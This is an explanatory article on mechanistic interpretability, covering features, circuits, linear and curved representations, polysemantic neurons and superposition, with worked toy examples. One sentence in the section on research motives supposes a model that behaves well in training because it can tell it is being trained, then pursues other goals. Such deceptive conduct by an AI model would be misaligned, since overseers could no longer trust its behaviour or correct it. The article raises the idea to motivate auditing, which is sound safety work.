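# Mechanistic interpretability: features, circuits and the search for the units of neural computation

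## What is mechanistic interpretability trying to achieve?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its answers. Researchers take a network apart into components, work out what each one does, and trace how they affect one another. This work is needed because nobody writes down the procedure that a network carries out. Developers instead design a training process, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note that developers almost never understand the resulting procedure, and do not need to in order to build the system.

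Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, named the field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers Olah one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme of this kind.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt "The capital of France is", for example, becomes five tokens. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. These vectors are the starting content of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream has one vector at each token position, and every later layer adds its result to these vectors. The stream itself does no computing. Each vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands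 in large ones.

The layers alternate between two types, attention layers and MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"). Leaving aside some rescaling, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. The output of one head at position $i$ is

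$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength with which position $i$ attends to position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head takes from the source and what it adds at the destination. In the example, a head can carry information about "France" to the last position, above "is", where the model has to predict the next word.

An MLP layer works on each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function (the common ReLU function turns negative sums into zero). The neuron then multiplies its own fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and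 a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traces how a model processes prompts that ask for a country's capital. At the end of layer 9, after one attention head has contributed to the answer, the country still has a higher probability than its capital. The MLP in layer 10 then adds a vector that points away from the country's name and towards the capital's, making the capital more probable than the country for the first time. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found similar additive updates for capitals, uppercasing and past tenses in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. Both papers study particular simple tasks, so neither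 result establishes a general law of MLP layers.

The weights, or parameters, of a network are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular prompt. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of possible activations, and any given activation contains more or less of it. For example, "towards Paris and away from France" is a direction in the residual stream. A single neuron is also a direction, the one along its own axis in its layer. The residual stream has no such natural axes, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream together with every matrix that connects to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no particular reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

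### Reverse engineering a program that nobody wrote

Researchers usually compare mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering compiled software. A programmer who has a program's binary but not its source code can still work out what the program does, with effort. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares a network's weights to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or direction to a variable. He concludes that although people often want interpretability to supply a short, simple explanation, they should expect it to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. Bereska and Gavves, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), describe the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps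 as explicit as pseudocode.

Many older methods have a narrower aim. A saliency map, for example, scores the parts of an input by how strongly the output depends on them. For an image classifier, it might highlight the pixels around a dog's face; for the prompt above, it would presumably highlight "capital" and "France". Even correct scores may not show how the model computed its output. A model that had memorised the pair France–Paris and one that applied a general "capital of" step to any country could produce much the same map, but they would behave differently on a country that rarely appeared in training. Sharkey and colleagues similarly trace attribution methods to the question of why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic work to the question of how a model solves a whole class of problems.

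Starting from small parts is also less likely to mislead researchers than testing a hunch about the whole, because networks contain so much correlated computation that tests will often support a plausible but wrong hypothesis. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who suspects that an image model contains a dog-head detector. The researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of a middle layer, and the probe works. But that layer may contain only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately, and the dog-head detector itself comes one layer later.

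### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The founding statement of the programme is an essay from March 2020, when Olah worked at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, make three claims about neural networks:

- **Features** are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in the activations of a layer, and often simply to single neurons.
- **Circuits** are sets of features together with the weights that connect them. People can study them rigorously, and can read algorithms off the weights.
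- **Universality**: analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The evidence came mainly from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its early layers contain neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. Positive weights, arranged in the shape of the curve, connect a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one of the same orientation. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the more sophisticated one. Using this understanding, the team set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, without copying the originals, and the handmade version closely mimicked the trained one. Researchers have put few explanations in the field through such a demanding test.

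Universality had less support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image models with different architectures, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They presented all three claims as speculative and compared them to the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

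Scale was the other obvious worry. In *Interpretability*, a call for research proposals for the funder Open Philanthropy, Olah (2021) estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons. He said this was by far the closest anyone had come to understanding a whole network. The largest circuit at the time covered about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

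### Why the choice of unit comes first

Olah argued in a 2022 note that we can't interpret a weight until we have interpreted the activations it connects, because a weight describes how one activation affects another. Similarly, someone reverse engineering a program can't understand the instruction `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for.

Researchers need to break a layer's activations into units because the volume of the space of possible activations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The model they studied was about as small as a complete transformer gets, with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, the layer would have $2^{512}$ possible states, or roughly $10^{154}$, far too many to inspect or even list. If the activations split into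 parts that each make sense separately, researchers only have to describe the parts, of which there may be hundreds or thousands. Bricken and colleagues see no other way to understand such a space.

Olah argues that even the small region of this space that real inputs reach is enormous. In any photograph, for example, an arbitrary object could enter the frame from any side, which already gives a great many ways to vary it. He once put considerable hope in the idea that researchers could study only that region and ignore the rest.

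The one real exception is Elhage and colleagues' analysis of very small transformers without MLP layers. They multiplied out the matrices to get paths running directly from input tokens to output tokens. We already know what the tokens are, so no intermediate units needed interpreting. This doesn't work with MLP layers, because their nonlinear step prevents the matrices on either side from being multiplied together.

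So the programme needs a decomposition into parts that people can understand one at a time. The argument from volume does not guarantee that such a decomposition exists, let alone that it follows boundaries visible in the architecture. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many respond to several unrelated things.

### What the explanations are for

Sharkey and colleagues say that we understand a network's decision-making when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They list five such goals: monitoring systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying their mechanisms, predicting what they will do in new situations, improving how they train and run, and extracting knowledge from them. The last goal could contribute directly to science, since a network that predicts protein structures better than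 any human-designed tool presumably represents something about proteins that biologists do not yet know. Olah writes in *Interpretability Dreams* that the structure inside networks is beautiful enough to deserve study even if safety concerns were less pressing.

Researchers nonetheless mention safety most often as their motive. In his 2021 call, Olah distinguishes problems that developers can anticipate and test for from those that nobody thought of. In the extreme case, a model might behave well during training because it can tell that it is being trained, then pursue other goals afterwards. Software engineers catch unanticipated faults partly by reading the code, and Olah wants auditors to be able to do the same with networks. As a small proof of concept, he cites an analysis of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. The analysis found neurons for mental health, pregnancy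 and parental status, among other attributes that studies of bias had tended to overlook.

The amount of understanding needed depends on the goal. Sharkey and colleagues think that even shallow descriptions may help with monitoring. For example, a detector that cannot distinguish a model recognising deception from a model practising it will still flag the second case. Repairing a model requires more understanding. Sharkey and colleagues discuss ROME, a 2022 technique for editing single facts in a language model. Later studies found flaws in it, and they conclude that the field has not yet found the right components to intervene on.

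*Interpretability Dreams* describes the most demanding goal, which is to support claims about a model's behavior on every input, such as "this model will never manipulate us". Machine learning normally measures average performance over some range of inputs, but a safety case would ideally also cover inputs unlike anything in training. Olah suggests that a complete list of a model's features would give researchers something finite to check. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and researchers now disagree about whether the field should still pursue it.

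### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Because these aims vary so much, people have used the word "mechanistic" loosely. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a strict definition, under which a valid explanation in this field must be model-level, causal-mechanistic, falsifiable and ontic.

*Model-level* means that the explanation concerns the neural network itself, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a method for choosing among those tokens and perhaps a search tool. An explanation of a chatbot's behaviour based on the reasoning it writes out is system-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that restricting explanations to the model is a limitation, since whole systems act in the world.

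A *causal-mechanistic* explanation runs step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate this with a metal rod that expands when heated. "All metals expand when heated" states a law but leaves out the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, so their average spacing increases and the rod gets longer. Correlations are not causal-mechanistic explanations either, and neither is a saliency map, which leaves out everything between the input and the output.

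The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls an explanation *falsifiable* if it yields testable predictions. For example, if the vector from layer 10 causes the model to rank the capital above the country, removing that vector should leave the country ranked above the capital. *Zoom In* had earlier set a similar standard, that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights.

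*Ontic* means that the explanation refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a causal chain, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. This is the hardest of the four conditions to check in a neural network. Neurons exist, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the variables that matter are generally unseen entities that researchers have to posit, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. They concede that no clear test exists for whether a feature is real. Instead, they adapt an argument from the philosophy of science: if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, even when researchers intervene on them, its success would be close to miraculous unless it were approximately true. Matching the network's final outputs is not enough, because two different algorithms can give the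 same answers. The argument is strongest where the predictions are very accurate, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some explanations noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for the computation they describe. It is also less useful for choosing between two rival sets of units that predict the activations about equally well.

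## What is a feature, and is it always a direction?

Since *Zoom In* made features the basic units of the field, researchers have used the word "feature" in at least five senses. The differences are easy to miss because the senses all pick out the same features in simple cases.

A toy network sorts pictures into red cubes, blue cubes, red eggs and blue eggs. One of its layers has two dimensions, with colour along one axis (red is +1, blue is −1) and shape along the other (cube is +1, egg is −1). A red cube produces the activation (1, 1) and a blue egg produces (−1, −1). The number of features in this layer depends on what we count as a feature.

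Many people use "feature" to mean a property of the input that humans recognise, such as "red", "cube" or "red cube". *An Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks* points out that this definition limits us to concepts we already understand, and a network may rely on properties that nobody has a word for. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because most such functions play no part in the network.

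A feature can also mean a direction, such as the colour axis or the diagonal on which red cubes score highest. But even this plane contains infinitely many directions, and most of them mean nothing in particular. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, therefore also requires the direction to have a specific function in the model. We can't check its function by looking only at one layer's activations, because it depends on what later layers do with them.

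Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, suggested defining a feature without relying on human concepts, as anything a large enough network would represent with its own neuron. They suspected that real networks store more features than they have neurons, so that a small network approximates a larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. But nobody has the larger network, and "large enough" is vague. A bigger version of the toy network might use one neuron for each class of object if it had four to spare, or one for each picture if it had thousands.

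Features can also mean the primitives of the algorithm that the network runs, which is the sense that best fits the comparison with reverse engineering. The objection is that there may be no unique algorithm. We could describe the toy network as a program with two variables, colour and shape, or as a table with four cases, and both descriptions give the right answer for every picture. The same thing happens in real networks small enough for researchers to test on every possible input. Researchers first described the MLP layer of one such network, trained on modular addition, as multiplying sines and cosines together. They later suggested that it approximates $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ with straight segments and takes the difference, which equals $xy$. Later still, they found that it approximates a trigonometric integral. The primitives in these descriptions of the same network depend on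 the level of detail.

Finally, many papers use "feature" for whatever a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a large set of units, called latents, with only a few active at once. In the toy layer, latents for red, blue, cube and egg would need two active units for each picture, while latents for the four classes would need only one. Training that rewards having few active units therefore favours the four classes, even if the next layer uses colour and shape separately. An SAE with enough latents could even memorise individual pictures. The features an SAE returns therefore depend partly on its size and training.

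In experiments, researchers mostly compromise by treating a feature as a recognisable property that a model represents and that they can alter inside the model with sensible effects on its behaviour. This definition is usually good enough for a particular experiment, but it doesn't specify what form the representation takes.

### Three assumptions in one hypothesis

The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. It combines three assumptions that can fail separately. Let $a(x)$ be the activation on input $x$, $c_i(x)$ the value of feature $i$, and $f_i$ the feature's direction.

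- The scalar assumption: a feature's value is one number, $c_i(x) \in \mathbb{R}$.
- The readout assumption: projecting the activation onto the direction approximately recovers that number, $c_i(x) \approx f_i \cdot a(x)$.
- The sum assumption: the whole activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, $a(x) = \sum_i c_i(x)\, f_i$.

Published statements of the hypothesis differ in which of these they include. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives only the weighted sum. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis as two claims, that representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that a model's state is a sparse sum of them.

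Even if every feature is a number that we can read off an activation by projection, the activation need not be the sum of those features. In a thought experiment from the field's online discussions, a model represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace. Fifty directions span this subspace, and each stands for an attribute such as size, furriness or tail length. The elephant direction is a particular mixture of all fifty attributes, each with a weight of roughly $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. Fifty dimensions have room for a thousand such mixtures that are nearly at right angles to each other. So a circuit that stores facts about elephants can project onto the elephant direction and get about 1 for an elephant and something small for a parrot, while a circuit that deals with allergies can project onto furriness instead.

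All 1,050 features in this model are single numbers, and projection recovers each of them. But we can't write the activation as a sum over all of them. When the input is an elephant, the elephant direction alone accounts for the whole activation, and so do the fifty attributes together. Adding both gives $2a(x)$. We could halve all the coefficients to correct the total, but then they would no longer be the numbers that the model's circuits use.

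Choosing one of the two sets doesn't help much either. If we describe the activation in terms of animals, the elephant circuit has a single input, but a circuit that reads size has a thousand small inputs. If we use attributes, the size circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit has fifty inputs. Any method that describes the layer with a single dictionary of directions, as an SAE does, will make some circuits look complicated.

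One could object that perhaps only the attributes deserve to be called features, because a model like this has no separate notion of an elephant and could not distinguish a small, pink, trunkless elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. That seems right, but we would still need the elephant direction to understand the circuits that read it. The problem would probably also remain if we added another fifty dimensions in which every animal has an arbitrary label of its own. How often real models are built this way is an empirical question.

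The readout formula also uses the same vector to write a feature and to read it, though it doesn't have to. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the readout can work even when the writing and reading vectors are almost at right angles. They have to line up closely only if both have lengths near 1. So "the direction of a feature" may be ambiguous even when the feature behaves linearly.

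### Evidence for directions

The idea goes back to word vectors. Older models such as Word2vec learn one fixed vector for each word, and subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Olah cites this result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) as a source of the intuition that directions are the meaningful units. The additive updates that Merullo and colleagues found for capitals and past tenses fit the same pattern. Both findings show that adding a vector can change one property, but not that every property works this way.

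In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. The network's input consisted only of lists of moves such as "E3", yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% reached by probes on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7%. When Li and colleagues edited the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board. The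 network seemed to use a feature that it did not represent as a direction.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes of colour. Colour is harder for a linear probe because, if we code ownership and whose turn it is as +1 or −1, a disc's colour is their product, and no linear function computes a product.

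Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board by adding a single vector at each layer. In 1,000 test positions where they flipped a disc, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors on the new board, compared with 0.12 using Li and colleagues' more elaborate method and 2.72 without an edit. So the direction affects the network's predictions. Later work found linear board representations in models of other sizes, including one with a single layer and a single attention head, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

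I would not treat this as strong evidence for the other two assumptions, though. Good linear probes for 64 squares support the readout assumption, but they don't show that the activation is the sum of those squares. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game the network often settles on legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so the board can't fully explain how it chooses moves. The exchange also made the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can respond to any failed linear probe by saying that the researchers tested the wrong property.

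### Circles and curves

Days of the week are hard to represent well with a single direction, because the week repeats and Sunday has to be next to Monday. Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature for latitude and longitude, by contrast, would probably split into two independent numbers. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and plotted what each group represented. The days and the months lay in order around circles in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

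On such a circle, day $k$ sits at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

One coordinate is not enough to identify the day, since days 1 and 6 have the same cosine. To see whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. The team then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything else at that token to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 weekday and 10 month problems, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate well with them.

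The most detailed case comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed width. The model has to keep count of the characters in the current line, although it sees only tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. A linear probe still predicts the count very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy does not show that a feature lies along one direction. Replacing the position on the curve with that of another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

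Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight line would not work. First, the model must tell 41 characters from 42 as well as 1 from 2. Placing 150 well-separated points on a straight line would require some activations to be far larger than others, whereas a curve can keep them all about the same size. Second, the model has to compare the character count with the width of the line of text. An attention head compares two vectors by taking their dot product. For points on a straight line, this just multiplies the two numbers, so the result keeps growing instead of peaking where they match. With a curve, the head can rotate one set of points so that each count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. The dot product then peaks near the end of the line of text.

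Researchers have since reported many such shapes, usually calling them "feature manifolds". *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes positions of stars and constellations on a sphere, apparently the first example of a curved surface that does not split into separate curves. Models can differ in how many dimensions they use for the same quantity. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that the row number in a table takes three or four dimensions in Google's Gemma models but collapses to one in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B.

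### Do models compute with these shapes?

A curve in the activations could be a by-product of the training data, and two papers from 2026 show how easily researchers can overestimate its role. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) returns to calendar problems with Llama-3.1-8B. When asked "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does not rotate halfway round the month circle, as one might guess. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, produced February.

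This is consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day or month at its own token. Those experiments show that the model reads the starting point from the circle, but not that it rotates the circle to find the answer. The addition also uses circles rather than single directions, but these are different circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers. Only 28 neurons in one MLP layer compute the sum for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

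*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The model represents numbers on a curve, but changing the value along a single direction was enough to change its choice, so the simpler description is sufficient for this task. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two occupy nearly perpendicular directions, and MLP neurons then compare them. Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to comparison and expect that other tasks may use more of the curve. If so, whether a feature is a direction depends on which computation uses it.

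### Is a curve still linear?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that all these circles and curves lie within a linear subspace of a few dimensions. Engels and colleagues accept this, and say that their features are non-linear only in that they need more than one dimension. Linear tools also still work. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a curved set of activations that encodes a model's estimate of an average, and finds that linear probes can distinguish different values at every layer.

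In his version of the reply, in the Anthropic updates, Olah separates two claims that *Toy Models of Superposition* had treated as one. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by addition and a longer vector represents more of the same feature. Olah considers the second claim much more important. Each point on a curve defines its own direction, so someone who wants to detect or add "Tuesday" can still use a single direction.

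However, this gives up the scalar assumption, which is a larger loss than it may seem. A curve contains infinitely many directions, and none of them is special. Olah hoped that a complete list of features would give researchers something finite to check. That now requires a list of curves and surfaces, and a way to find them. An SAE instead returns a few latents that each cover part of the curve. The appeal to subspaces is also weak by itself, because any set of activations lies in some linear subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space. It is informative only when the subspace is small and when adding and scaling work as Olah requires. Smith similarly complains in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that people can usually rescue the feature hypothesis by making the definition of a feature vaguer.

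We also need a way to tell a true curve from a few separate directions that happen to form a ring. Olah proposed continuity as evidence. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, a continuous feature is the more natural description. Engels and colleagues had seen something like this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

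Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the days in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but an equally large move off the ring changed it by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts from ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days and left the space between them empty. The best-known circular feature may therefore be seven separate states. This result doesn't carry over to the character count, which takes 150 closely spaced values, but it means a smooth curve through a few averages is not evidence of a continuous feature.

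### A representation by size

Olah also says that if features did not add and scale in the required way, linearity would really have failed and it would be "back to the drawing board". Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found such a failure in a small recurrent network, described in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector. Theirs had to memorise up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and repeat them in order.

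The linear solution would store each position in its own subspace, and the largest networks, with 1,024 dimensions, did exactly that. Swapping the contents of one subspace changed the corresponding symbol every time. In networks with 48 or 64 dimensions the same test failed completely, although these networks solved at least 95% of the problems. Their memory instead looks roughly like

$$h \approx \sum_j s_j\, e(t_j),$$

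where $e(t_j)$ is the direction for the symbol at position $j$, and the scale $s_j$ shrinks with each position. A symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and only its size indicates its place in the sequence. The network outputs the largest component, removes it, and goes on to the next, so Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. When they replaced symbols by adding vectors of the right size, they got the intended output 83% of the time with 48 dimensions and 87% with 64.

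The formula is still a weighted sum of directions, but no projection can isolate the third symbol, because the layers of the onion overlap in every direction. Scaling also fails, since a larger vector represents the same symbol earlier in the sequence rather than more of that symbol. This refutes the claim that networks only ever use linear representations, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The symbols in an onion can be read only in a fixed order, which suits this task and few others, and the larger networks had room for separate subspaces and used those instead. Csordás and colleagues did not test any transformers, but they suspect that large language models may face similar pressure, because these models fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream.

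## Why did researchers stop treating neurons as the units?

In image models, neurons often worked well as units. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues believed that there was usually a simple explanation for what a neuron did. But one neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these shared some subtle visual property, the team generated images that made the neuron respond as strongly as possible. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shared property.

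A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981 and notes that neuroscientists call it mixed selectivity. Language models made polysemanticity much harder to ignore. In the small transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, fewer than 2%. Some of the failures may reflect GPT-4's limits rather than the neurons.

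Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that we can't consider separately.

### Superposition

One circuit in InceptionV1 suggested how such neurons might arise. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network therefore mixes cars with dogs after it has already separated them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

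The general hypothesis is that networks represent more features than a layer has dimensions, using directions that are nearly at right angles. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) tested whether training ever produces such an arrangement, using artificial data whose features were known exactly.

Each input $x$ in their experiment is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into a vector $h = Wx$ with only $m$ dimensions, then tries to rebuild the original:

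$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ contains a learned offset for each feature. Training minimises the squared errors $(x_i - x'_i)^2$, each weighted by the importance of its feature. Elhage and colleagues varied the number and importance of the features, the number of dimensions and, above all, the sparsity $S$.

Without the ReLU, the model keeps the $m$ most important features, at right angles to each other, and drops the rest, regardless of sparsity. With the ReLU, it does the same when most features are active most of the time, but stores more than $m$ features when they are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues gave it five features and two dimensions. As they increased the sparsity, it went from storing two features to storing four at 80%, in two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and all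 five at 90%, arranged as a pentagon.

### Three features in two dimensions

We can work out a smaller case by hand. Suppose three equally important features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is $-\tfrac12$. So, with $b = 0$,

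$$W^TW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If only the first feature is active, $x = (1, 0, 0)$ becomes $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the model recovers $(1, 0, 0)$ exactly. If the first two features are active, $(1, 1, 0)$ becomes $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$ and then $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, so both come back at half strength. If the second feature is weaker, as in $(1, 0.4, 0)$, the output is $(0.8, 0, 0)$ and the second feature is lost. If all three features are equally active, as in $(1, 1, 1)$, they cancel and the output is $(0, 0, 0)$.

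The triangle therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability $p$, always with the value 1. The triangle's expected squared error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. The alternative, giving two features a dimension each and always guessing the average for the third, has an expected error of $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, the triangle's error is more than twice the alternative's, but at $p = 0.05$ it is about one twelfth. The two errors are equal at $p = \tfrac13$, where the better arrangement switches abruptly. Elhage and colleagues saw similar jumps in their trained models and call them phase changes.

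The ReLU is essential because it removes the negative errors, so they add nothing to the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

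Larger toy models also produced regular shapes. To find them, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets,

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. In the triangle, $D_i = 1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$. When they trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which look like a cube with one face twisted). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which asks how electrons on a sphere would spread out. There is a good chance, in the team's view, that such neat geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model.

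Real features also depend on one another. In the toy models, features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. This fits the suggestion that cars and dogs can share neurons because they rarely appear together.

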